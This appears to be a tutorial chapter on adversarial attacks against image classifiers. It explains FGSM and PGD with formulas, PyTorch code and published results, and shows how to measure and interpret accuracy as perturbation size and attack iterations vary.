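Goodfellow and colleagues first ran FGSM on MNIST with an ε of 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. A softmax classifier, a linear model with one score per digit, got 99.9% of the attacked images wrong. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. An ε of 0.25 is about 64/255, which would be a large change to a photograph. The researchers justified it by noting that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits easily. Training the maxout network on digits with random changes of ±ε hardly helped, as it still got 86.2% of the attacked images wrong.

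They wrote that ordinary data augmentation adds changes people expect in the test set, such as shifting the picture sideways, whereas FGSM produces inputs that are "unlikely to occur naturally" but expose flaws in the classifier. This is a weaker claim than the one people make when they use an FGSM curve to predict how a classifier will handle fog or new camera angles.

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a standard network with a clean error rate of about 22% on ImageNet. FGSM raised the error rate to roughly 63% to 69% for ε from 2/255 to 32/255. Oddly, almost all the damage came at the smallest size, and a sixteenfold increase added about six points at most. The paper also gives accuracies at individual sizes for FGSM and for a variant that takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The figures for the two methods come from separate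 training runs.

| One-step attack on a standard model | Clean | ε = 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |

In the second row, doubling ε from 8/255 to 16/255 made the attack slightly weaker. The same happened with a deeper network, whose accuracy rose from 30.0% to 31.6%.

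In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured accuracy under FGSM perturbations of up to 128/255. Accuracy stayed roughly level until 32/255 and then fell almost to zero. They suggest that perturbations this large destroy the picture, so that people can't recognise it either.

The level stretch can occur because FGSM moves every value by the full ε, in a direction chosen at the starting point, and never tries smaller perturbations. By contrast, the strongest possible attack can't get weaker as ε grows, since every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 16/255. Suppose that along FGSM's direction the loss rises by 0.5 for each 1/255 up to 4/255, then falls by 0.2 for each 1/255. FGSM raises the loss by 2 at 4/255 but by only 0.4 at 12/255, so the classifier may get an image right at 12/255 that it got wrong at 4/255.

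*Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness* (2017) explains FGSM's poor performance against a more strongly nonlinear classifier on MNIST by noting that the best direction at the start may not stay the best unless the classifier is linear. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest possible perturbation. A flat FGSM accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that a network is as robust to perturbations of 16/255 as to those of 2/255. One partial fix is to count an image as wrong at a given ε if any smaller step along the same line already fooled the network. This adds little computation because it reuses the same gradient, and it ensures that accuracy can't rise as ε grows.

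### The dispute over linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues took FGSM's success as evidence that adversarial perturbations exist because networks behave too much like linear functions, in which thousands of tiny changes add up. Earlier speculation had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. In a linear function with n weights of average magnitude m, the score changes by εmn, which grows with the number of pixel values while ε stays fixed. They also plotted a maxout network's scores for one MNIST digit along the FGSM direction. The lines were visibly made of straight pieces, and the same wrong answers held over wide ranges of ε.

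Some later theory supports using a single gradient step. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that one step along the gradient is enough to flip the output of such a network with high probability. The step is shorter than the input by a factor of about the square root of the number of input values, which would be about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to fully connected networks with more layers. Both proofs assume random weights, though, and training changes the weights.

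Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the argument from dimension. Adding pixels increases both the change in score and the score itself, so their ratio need not change. To test this, they enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels. They also built two classes that differ only in whether the right half is black or white. A linear classifier separates these perfectly, and pushing an image to the boundary turns its right half grey, which a person would also find ambiguous. So neither linearity nor a large number of pixels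 is enough to cause the problem. In the worked example above, too, a change of 0.96 flips the answer only because the original score was smaller than that.

Researchers can measure how close to linear trained networks are over the distance FGSM travels. Many networks consist of exactly linear pieces joined at kinks, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for finding every kink along a straight line between two images. The line between an image and its FGSM version crossed many pieces, whereas it would have stayed within one if the linear explanation held strictly. In a comparison using normal training, the FGSM direction usually had more pieces per unit of distance than a random direction. The median ratio was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ranged from 0.99 to 1.76.

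Crossing many kinks would matter little if the slope hardly changed at each, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. They found an average difference of more than 250% and concluded that the linear explanation's basic assumption is false. That seems right for the strict version of the assumption, although a few images with very small starting gradients could inflate an average of relative differences. FGSM can work without a constant gradient, as long as the loss rises on balance until the classifier's answer changes. This fits a curve that drops steeply at 2/255 and then goes flat.

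Sotoudeh and Thakur also found up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained to resist attacks. Similarly, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial training flattens the boundaries between classes, which curve more within the directions where they are closest than within random directions. If too much linearity caused the vulnerability, more robust networks should be less linear. However, a linear function with a gentle slope is perfectly robust, so steepness may matter more than straightness. Paiton and colleagues also found the boundary close to test images throughout subspaces of up to 50 perpendicular directions, which supports Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that adversarial images fill broad regions rather than scattered pockets.

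Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute them to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point to the enormous range of inputs that a network confidently puts in each class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, these inputs vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. They also note that the linear theory has trouble explaining why multi-step attacks such as PGD succeed more often than FGSM.

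## Making test images with many gradient steps

PGD usually does more damage than FGSM because it recomputes the gradient after every small move. An example with only two pixel values shows why this matters. Let a and b be the changes to the two values, in units of ε, so that each has to stay between −1 and 1. Suppose the loss is

$$L(a,b)=2a+0.3b-ab$$

The gradient entries are 2 − b for a and 0.3 − a for b. On the unmodified image, a and b are both zero, so the entries are 2 and 0.3. Both entries are positive, so FGSM raises a and b by the full ε, reaching (1, 1), where the loss is 1.3.

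FGSM raises b too far because it fixes its direction at the start, and the gradient entry for b turns negative once a passes 0.3. The table shows the steps PGD takes from the unmodified image. At each step, PGD moves each value up or down by 0.25, according to the sign of its entry in the current gradient.

| Step | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.513 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.900 |
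| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.388 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 2.000 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.25 | 2.175 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.50 | 2.350 |
| 7 | 1 | −0.75 | 2.525 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 2.700 |

PGD raises b for two steps and then lowers it for six, exceeding FGSM's loss at the third step. From the fifth step on, each update would push a beyond 1, and the projection brings it back to 1. The loss of 2.7 at (1, −1) is the highest in the square. Shorter FGSM steps wouldn't have helped, since the loss rises all the way along the diagonal to 1.3 at the corner.

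### The algorithm for both norms

For an ℓ∞ limit, Mądry and colleagues write one PGD update as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{t},y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the image to the allowed region. For an ℓ2 limit they step along the gradient g itself, rescaled to a fixed length:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,g/\lVert g\rVert_2\big)$$

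The name says "descent" although the loss climbs, because the method is ordinary projected gradient descent on the negative of the loss.

This PyTorch function runs either version once on a batch of images. As with FGSM, the model has to be in evaluation mode, and the function that the attack differentiates should include normalisation.

```python
def length(v):                        # l2 length, one number per image
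    return v.flatten(1).norm(dim=1).clamp_min(1e-12).view(-1, 1, 1, 1)

def pgd(x, y, eps, alpha, steps, norm):
    if norm == "linf":                                    # random start
        d = torch.empty_like(x).uniform_(-eps, eps)
    else:
        d = torch.randn_like(x)
        d = eps * torch.rand_like(x[:, :1, :1, :1]) * d / length(d)
    x_adv = (x + d).clamp(0, 1)
    worst = x.clone()
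    worst_margin = torch.full_like(x[:, 0, 0, 0], -float("inf"))

    for t in range(steps + 1):
        x_adv = x_adv.detach().requires_grad_(True)
        z = model(normalize(x_adv))
        wrong = z.scatter(1, y[:, None], -float("inf")).amax(1)
        margin = (wrong - z.gather(1, y[:, None])[:, 0]).detach()
        better = margin > worst_margin                    # keep the worst point
        worst[better] = x_adv.detach()[better]
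        worst_margin[better] = margin[better]
        if t == steps:
            break
        loss = F.cross_entropy(z, y, reduction="sum")
        g, = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x_adv)
        if norm == "linf":                                # step and project
            d = (x_adv + alpha * g.sign() - x).clamp(-eps, eps)
        else:
            d = x_adv + alpha * g / length(g) - x
            d = d * (eps / length(d)).clamp(max=1)
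        x_adv = (x + d).clamp(0, 1)                       # valid pixel range
    return worst, worst_margin > 0
```

The random start for ℓ∞ adds an independent random amount between −ε and ε to every pixel value. For ℓ2, the code picks a random direction and then a random length up to ε. Drawing a point uniformly from the ℓ2 region would almost always start the attack near the edge, because for a CIFAR-10 image about 95% of such points lie more than 0.999ε from the original.

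The ℓ∞ projection clips each coordinate of the change to between −ε and ε, while the ℓ2 projection scales the whole change down if its length exceeds ε. With ε = 1, a change of (1.2, −0.9) has length 1.5, so the ℓ∞ projection gives (1, −0.9) and the ℓ2 projection gives (0.8, −0.6). The corner (1, −1) from the worked example lies outside the ℓ2 limit of 1. The highest loss within that limit is 2.10, at about (0.96, −0.28), while a single normalised step of length 1 gives 1.88.

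After projecting, the code clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping can only move a value back towards the original, so it never breaks the ε limit. As with FGSM, rounding matters when images are saved. It can entirely erase a small ℓ2 perturbation, such as one of length 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image.

The last image PGD produces isn't always the worst one it has visited, so the code keeps track of the worst one. It compares points by their margin, the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the correct class, which is positive when the classifier errs. Cross-entropy would be a poor basis for this comparison because it can be higher for a point the classifier gets right than for one it gets wrong. For example, with the correct class listed first, probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give a cross-entropy of 1.08 and a correct classification, while 0.45,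 0.55 and 0 give a cross-entropy of 0.80 and an error. Images that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation count as errors whatever the attack does to them.

Without the random start, ℓ∞ PGD becomes the basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced a year before PGD. Their version starts from the unmodified image and combines projection and clipping in one operation. In Papernot and colleagues' cleverhans library, a true-or-false setting controls whether PGD uses a random start. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider the two methods so similar that running both is less useful than running one of them and a different kind of attack.

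### Step size and iteration count

The step size α and the number of steps must together be large enough for the attack to reach any point in the allowed region. Under ℓ∞, no pixel value can move farther than α times the number of steps. A pixel value is ε from the edge of the region if the attack starts from the unmodified image, but it may have to move 2ε, from one edge to the other, if the start is random. In one set of experiments, Mądry and colleagues used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, for a total of 2.5ε, so that PGD could reach the edge from any starting point and still have some movement left.

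| Attack | Step size | Steps | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method, ε = 8/255 | 1/255 | 10 | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training, ε = 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 test, ε = 8/255 | 2/255 | 20 | 5ε |
| Taori and colleagues, both ℓ∞ sizes | 0.03ε | 100 | 3ε |
| Taori and colleagues, both ℓ2 sizes | 0.1ε | 100 | 10ε |

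By this measure, the 40-step MNIST attack was too short for some starting points. Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel value by at most 0.4, while the allowed range can be as wide as 0.6. The 100-step attacks that Taori and colleagues ran on ImageNet models were long enough by the same measure.

Passing it doesn't guarantee success, because PGD may not move straight to the best point. In the two-value example, the best point differs from the unmodified image by only ε in each value, but PGD travelled 2ε to reach it because b first moved the wrong way. With the basic iterative method's reach of 1.25ε, PGD would have stopped after five steps at a loss of 2.175. Starting from the far corner (−1, 1), PGD needs 14 steps of the same size, or a reach of 3.5ε.

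Large steps let PGD move further from its starting point but make it harder to converge. A signed step changes every pixel value by exactly α unless projection or clipping intervenes, so PGD with a large α can jump back and forth across a peak in the loss. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) compared PGD with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, with and without momentum, on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Momentum carries part of the previous step into the next. Steps of ε/4 with momentum most often gave the lowest accuracy, so it is sensible to try ε/4 first, along with a smaller and a larger value.

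Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss tended to level off below what their own method, Auto-PGD, reached by halving the step size when progress stalls. They warn against judging an attack's strength by its iteration count, since a run that has levelled off gains little from further steps.

The number of steps needed depends on the network. Mądry and colleagues attacked three versions of a wide CIFAR-10 network, using all 10,000 test images and an ε of 8/255.

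| Training | Clean | FGSM | FGSM after a random start | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Seven steps were nearly enough against the standard network, but 20 steps lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by another 4.2 points. The FGSM-trained network scored higher on FGSM images than on clean ones because it had overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces, and PGD fooled it on every image. A random start made FGSM more effective against the standard network but less effective against the PGD-trained one.

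Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and steps of 1/255, generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 iterations. However, attacking one defence took a million. They suggest doubling the number of iterations and checking that the attack doesn't fool more images.

### Restarts

A PGD run can end on a local maximum, a point where every small move lowers the loss even though a higher loss exists elsewhere. Another run from a new random start may reach a higher loss. An image counts as correctly classified only if no run makes the network misclassify it. Averaging the runs' accuracies would overstate accuracy under attack, because different runs may succeed on different images.

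On their adversarially trained MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy with one run of 40 steps and 91.8% with one run of 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 90.4% with 20 runs of 40 steps and 89.3% with 20 runs of 100 steps. Restarts and extra steps each found errors that the other had missed. According to Carlini and colleagues, earlier work found that at least ten random starting points are effective. Not every measurement needs that many, but they recommend trying random starts at least once to see whether the results change much.

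### The loss function

PGD can climb any function that increases as the classifier gets closer to an error. Cross-entropy is the usual choice, and its weakness is visible in its gradient:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

The z terms are the logits, the p terms are the probabilities, and y is the correct class. If the network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, then p_y − 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so the gradient is nearly zero. A signed step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, not its size, but computer arithmetic can round a tiny entry to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the step leaves that pixel value unchanged.

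The main alternative is the margin loss, which is the same quantity the code uses to choose the worst point:

$$\mathrm{margin}=\max_{i\ne y} z_i-z_y$$

The margin loss's gradient doesn't shrink merely because the network is confident. Across the 43 networks Croce and Hein tested, accuracy under PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4 averaged 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. Replacing this PGD with Auto-PGD lowered the average by only about one point for either loss, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. In one extreme case, a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30% kept 79.67% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.16% when Auto-PGD used a rescaled margin loss and targeted particular wrong classes.

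The margin loss doesn't always give a stronger attack than cross-entropy. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, accuracy was 94.0% after 40 steps with the margin loss and 93.2% with cross-entropy. On their CIFAR-10 network, 30 steps with the margin loss gave a slightly weaker attack than 20 steps with cross-entropy. It is safest to run both attacks and count an image as misclassified if either succeeds.

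### Targeted or untargeted

The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class in advance and takes steps that lower the loss computed with that class as the label. The code above would then pass the target to `cross_entropy` and subtract the step instead of adding it. The margin still uses the true label, since any error counts.

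An untargeted attack on ImageNet may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues wanted more interesting mistakes, so they targeted the least likely class instead. This is an odd choice for measuring accuracy, since confusing two breeds lowers accuracy as much as confusing a dog with an aeroplane.

Targeted attacks can still help an evaluation that counts every error. They maximize a different function from untargeted attacks and sometimes find errors that untargeted runs miss, even though the untargeted problem is in theory no harder, since success at any target also counts as untargeted success. Croce and Hein compared five untargeted restarts of Auto-PGD with nine targeted runs, one for each of the wrong classes that scored highest on the clean image. The targeted runs gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet,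 by as much as 12.5 points. On MNIST the untargeted runs were usually slightly stronger.

That comparison gave the targeted attack more computation, with nine runs against five. However, *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) gave both kinds of attack the same amount of computation. Its MultiTargeted attack, which targets different wrong classes in turn but counts any error as a success, was still effective compared with regular versions of PGD.

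### What the attack costs

Each PGD step requires one forward pass, which computes the logits, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. Checking the final image requires one more forward pass. The table counts passes separately for each of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set and the 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set.

| Attack | Test set | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
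| FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| PGD, 20 steps | CIFAR-10 | 210,000 | 200,000 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 10 starts | CIFAR-10 | 10.1 million | 10 million |
| PGD, 100 steps | ImageNet | 5.05 million | 5 million |

These figures are for one perturbation size, so a curve with eight sizes takes eight times as much computation. A backward pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass if the software computes only the gradient for the image, as the code above does. Calling `loss.backward()` on a network whose weights still require gradients also computes the weight gradients, which the attack doesn't use, and this roughly doubles the arithmetic in the backward pass.

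The attack can also stop updating an image once the network misclassifies it, since accuracy under attack depends only on whether some allowed perturbation succeeds. This saves a lot of computation on standard networks, most of which fail within a few steps, but much less on robust ones. Stopping early doesn't suit a study that needs the highest loss for each image.

Taori and colleagues attacked most models on a class-balanced tenth of the validation set, because running their four 100-step attacks on the full set would take 20 million backward passes per model, or about 4 billion for all 204 models. With 5,000 images, sampling error is at most about 1.4 percentage points in either direction at the 95% level. This is precise enough to compare models that differ widely, but not to rank close ones.

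### How strong PGD is

Mądry and colleagues placed PGD inside a larger problem, which they call a saddle point problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The expectation is the same average worst-case loss that appears in the equality between attacks and shifted distributions, where 𝒟 is the original distribution and 𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations. The attacker looks for the perturbation that maximizes the loss on each image, and the trainer chooses the network's weights, θ, to make the average of these maximum losses small. It is hard to know whether PGD comes close to the inner maximum, because a neural network's loss can have many separate peaks.

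To explore those peaks, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 20 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The loss rose quickly and levelled off at similar values after a small number of steps. They then took five images from each dataset and restarted PGD 100,000 times around each one, continuing each run until the loss levelled off. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, on both standard and adversarially trained networks, but they were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

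The runs ended at different peaks. The distances between their end points were close to those expected between random points in the allowed region, or about 1.4 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Halfway between two peaks, the loss was lower than at either peak but still well above its value at a random point. Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, and larger perturbations were less closely aligned with that gradient.

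From these results they conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input would find significantly higher peaks than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. The conjecture extrapolates from the measured grouping of the losses to all other gradient attacks. Similar losses across restarts also don't show that PGD has found high peaks, because if a network's gradients were uninformative everywhere, every run could stop at a similarly low loss.

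Something like this happened with their own MNIST network. The first version of the paper reported that the network kept fairly good accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations of length 4.5, even though it was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks. A later version withdrew that reading. An attack that uses only the network's predicted labels showed that it was far more fragile, and the researchers suggested that PGD lacks a useful gradient because the network thresholds pixels. A small change to a pixel well below the threshold doesn't change the output, so the gradient entry for that pixel is zero. This shows that a network can resist PGD without being robust, but it doesn't refute the conjecture, which concerns attacks that use gradients.

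For the ℓ∞ attacks these networks were trained to resist, the accuracies first reported were close to those found with stronger attacks. Earlier reports gave the public CIFAR-10 network 47.04% accuracy under attack at ε = 8/255. Croce and Hein reduced this to 44.04% with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and MultiTargeted, a form of PGD, reduced it to 44.03%. On the public MNIST network at ε = 0.3, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy from 89.62% to 88.50%. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* got a lower figure, 88.21%, with ordinary PGD by tuning its optimiser, step size and loss. Two or three years of improved attacks therefore lowered the measured accuracy of these two networks by only one to three percentage points.

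Other defences did much worse. Of the 49 non-random networks that Croce and Hein retested, 13 had accuracy under attack more than ten points below the published figure. Most papers had relied on PGD or weaker versions such as FGSM, often with a fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. Even if the conjecture is right about well-tuned PGD, it doesn't show that PGD with default settings is reliable on an unfamiliar network.

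## Measuring accuracy against perturbation size and iteration count

PGD can miss errors when its settings don't suit the network, so a single figure for accuracy under attack is hard to interpret. Researchers learn more by plotting accuracy over two sweeps. The first fixes ε and adds gradient steps until accuracy stops falling. The second varies ε, using a number of steps that was sufficient in the first.

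Varying the number of iterations mainly tests the attack, because a network's true worst-case accuracy at a given perturbation size ε doesn't depend on how long the attack runs. Varying ε shows how the network's worst-case accuracy changes with perturbation size, as long as the attack gets close to the worst case at every ε.

### Running the iteration sweep

It is useful to plot accuracy at 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 steps, since most of the drop usually comes early. One run can supply every point if the code records the first step at which the network misclassifies each image. Accuracy at 20 steps is then the share of images not misclassified by step 20. This only works if the step size doesn't depend on the total number of steps, as with ε/4. If the step size is set by a rule such as 2.5ε divided by the number of steps, changing the total changes PGD's path, so each point needs its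 own run.

With a random start, accuracy at zero steps is accuracy under random noise, so clean accuracy needs a separate point on the plot.

If doubling the iteration count from 100 to 200 fools only three more images out of 1,000, another doubling is unlikely to change a conclusion that rests on differences of several percentage points. Repeating the sweep at two or three values of ε is worthwhile, because a count that is enough at 2/255 may be too small at 16/255. A flat accuracy curve doesn't prove that the attack has found the worst case, since a stuck attack also produces one.

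Researchers trained a CIFAR-10 network in the ordinary way, but on images rebuilt from the features of an adversarially trained network. Its clean accuracy was about 84%. Under ℓ2 attacks with an ε of 0.25, its accuracy levelled off at 48.27% as they increased the number of attack steps up to 2,500. Other step sizes and another loss function lowered it by no more than two percentage points.

### Choosing the sizes

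Standard networks lose accuracy at much smaller perturbation sizes than adversarially trained ones. For a standard network, a reasonable grid is 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, all divided by 255. The small sizes matter because FGSM at about 0.13/255 lowered the accuracy of Bar-Shalom and colleagues' ResNet50 by 21 percentage points. A grid that starts at 2/255 would miss most of the decline in a network like that. For an adversarially trained network, 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16, also divided by 255, are more informative. A plot that compares both types of network needs both sets of sizes, plus extra points wherever accuracy falls by more than about 15 percentage points between adjacent sizes.

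PGD's step size has to scale with ε. A fixed step of 2/255 is sensible when ε is 8/255, but when ε is 0.5/255 it moves every pixel value from one edge of the allowed range to the other. Setting the step to ε/4 avoids this.

As with FGSM, an image that the classifier gets wrong under PGD at one perturbation size should count as an error at all larger sizes. The uncorrected curve is still worth keeping, because a rise in accuracy as the perturbation grows is a sign of a weak attack.

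### A baseline of random noise

A sweep over perturbation sizes should include a second accuracy curve for random noise of the same size. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the simplest choice is to add +ε or −ε to each pixel value at random. Before clipping, this noise has the same ℓ∞ size and ℓ2 length as an FGSM perturbation. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has about 58% of that ℓ2 length. Under an ℓ2 limit, the equivalent is a random direction scaled to length ε.

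The gap between the noise curve and the attack curve shows how much of the accuracy loss comes from choosing the perturbation's direction. If both curves fall together, the perturbation's size alone is enough to cause the errors.

Testing one noisy copy of each image estimates average accuracy under noise, while PGD keeps the worst of the many points it visits. A stricter baseline draws as many noisy copies of each image as PGD takes steps, so 100 copies for a 100-step attack, and counts an error if the network misclassifies any of them.

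### Error bars

Attacks are expensive, so many researchers run them on a sample of the test set. If the sample has n images and the measured accuracy is p, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p\;\pm\;1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At an accuracy of 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 images and 1.0 for 10,000. The formula fails near 0% and 100%, where it gives a margin close to zero. If the network misclassifies all 1,000 attacked images, the upper end of the interval is about 3/n, where n is the number of images, or 0.3%.

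An example in the instructions for the RobustBench software shows how misleading a tiny sample can be. Croce and colleagues load 50 CIFAR-10 images and attack a network with a shortened version of AutoAttack, which leaves 52% accuracy. The same network's listed figure is 59.53%. The shortened attack is weaker than the full one, so it should have left a higher accuracy. With only 50 images, though, the interval around 52% runs from about 38% to 66%. Clean accuracy on the sample was 92%, compared with 89.69% overall, so the images weren't unusually hard to classify without an attack.

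Using the same images for every network and every perturbation size makes comparisons much more precise. Suppose we attack two networks using the same 1,000 images, and only the first network is correct on 40 of them, while only the second is correct on 70. The second network's accuracy is 3 points higher, with a margin of error of about 2 points, which depends on the 110 images where only one network is correct. If we had used a separate random set of 1,000 images for each network and both had scored near 50%, the margin would have been 4.4 points, which is larger than the 3-point difference.

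These intervals account only for the random sampling of images. They leave out variation between training runs, which researchers have to measure by training the same network several times. They also leave out errors that the attack missed, which can only make the measured accuracy too high.

### When the true label may change

A sweep over perturbation sizes assumes that the correct label stays the same, but a large enough perturbation changes it. Croce and colleagues use limits from earlier work that are meant to be too small to change the label: an ℓ∞ size of 8/255 or an ℓ2 size of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and an ℓ∞ size of 4/255 on ImageNet.

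Accuracy is only worth measuring for ε below 0.5 on the 0–1 scale (127.5/255), because an attacker who can change every pixel value by that much can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The network has to give all these grey images one label, so its true worst-case accuracy on a test set with ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM.

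Perfect accuracy can become impossible at a much smaller perturbation size. If a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog differ by at most 40/255 in every pixel value, the image halfway between them is within 20/255 of both. Whatever label the network gives that image, an attacker with an ε of 20/255 can use it to make the network misclassify at least one of the two pictures.

No formula gives the perturbation size at which a person would change their answer, so the practical test is to show people the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues examined the digits that their ℓ2 attack produced at a perturbation length of 4.5 and judged that the changes could confuse even a human. A sweep can include larger perturbations to check that the attack still works, but accuracy at those sizes isn't a fair score for the network.

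### Reading a curve

Consider two hypothetical CIFAR-10 networks. Model A resembles a standard network and model B an adversarially trained one.

| ε (of 255) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 94% | 60% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Model B | 84% | 80% | 74% | 62% | 46% |

For each image, let r be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it, with r set to zero if the network is already wrong. The true accuracy at ε is the share of images with r greater than ε, so a drop between two values of ε is the share of images whose r falls in that range. Model A loses 40 points between 1/255 and 2/255, so the attack found an error between those two distances for 40% of the test images.

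Each curve starts at clean accuracy, where A leads by 10 points. Clean accuracy also helps predict accuracy on natural distribution shifts, so researchers correct for it when they calculate effective robustness.

The early slope shows how many images can be misclassified after a very small perturbation. Accuracy falls by 34 points for A and 4 points for B between perturbation sizes of 0 and 1/255. This interval is too wide to show whether A's fall starts immediately, but measurements at 0.25/255 and 0.5/255 would.

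The perturbation size at which accuracy halves is a convenient single number, but "half" commonly means either half the model's clean accuracy or an accuracy of 50%. Half of A's clean accuracy is 47%, which A reaches at about 1.3/255 by linear interpolation between the measured points. Half of B's is 42%, and B is still above that at 8/255, so its entry is "more than 8/255". Accuracy falls to 50% at 1.25/255 for A and 7/255 for B.

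A plateau at zero accuracy, like A's beyond 4/255, means that the attack already succeeds on every image. A plateau above zero is ambiguous. The remaining images may be far from any input the model misclassifies, or a larger ε may not make the attack more effective, as with the flat FGSM curves that Kurakin and colleagues measured on ImageNet. A strong untargeted attack can also push a ten-class network's accuracy well below the 10% expected by chance, because it steers each image away from the correct label.

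The curves cross where 94 − 34ε equals 84 − 4ε, at an ε of about 0.33/255, with both networks at 82.7%. A is more accurate below that size and B above it. Testing only at 0 and 8/255 would show that the order reverses somewhere in between, but not that it reverses so close to zero. For most purposes this favours B, since hardly any real disturbance that changes pixel values would be smaller than a third of one step in an image file.

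### The area under the curve

Researchers sometimes want one score for a whole curve. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, define a normalised area. With f(ε) for accuracy at size ε, and a range from ε₀ to ε₁, the score is

$$R=\frac{1}{f(\varepsilon_0)\,(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0)}\int_{\varepsilon_0}^{\varepsilon_1} f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

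The integral is the area under the curve. Dividing it by the width of the range gives the mean accuracy, and dividing the mean by f(ε₀), normally the clean accuracy, gives the average share of the starting accuracy that the network keeps.

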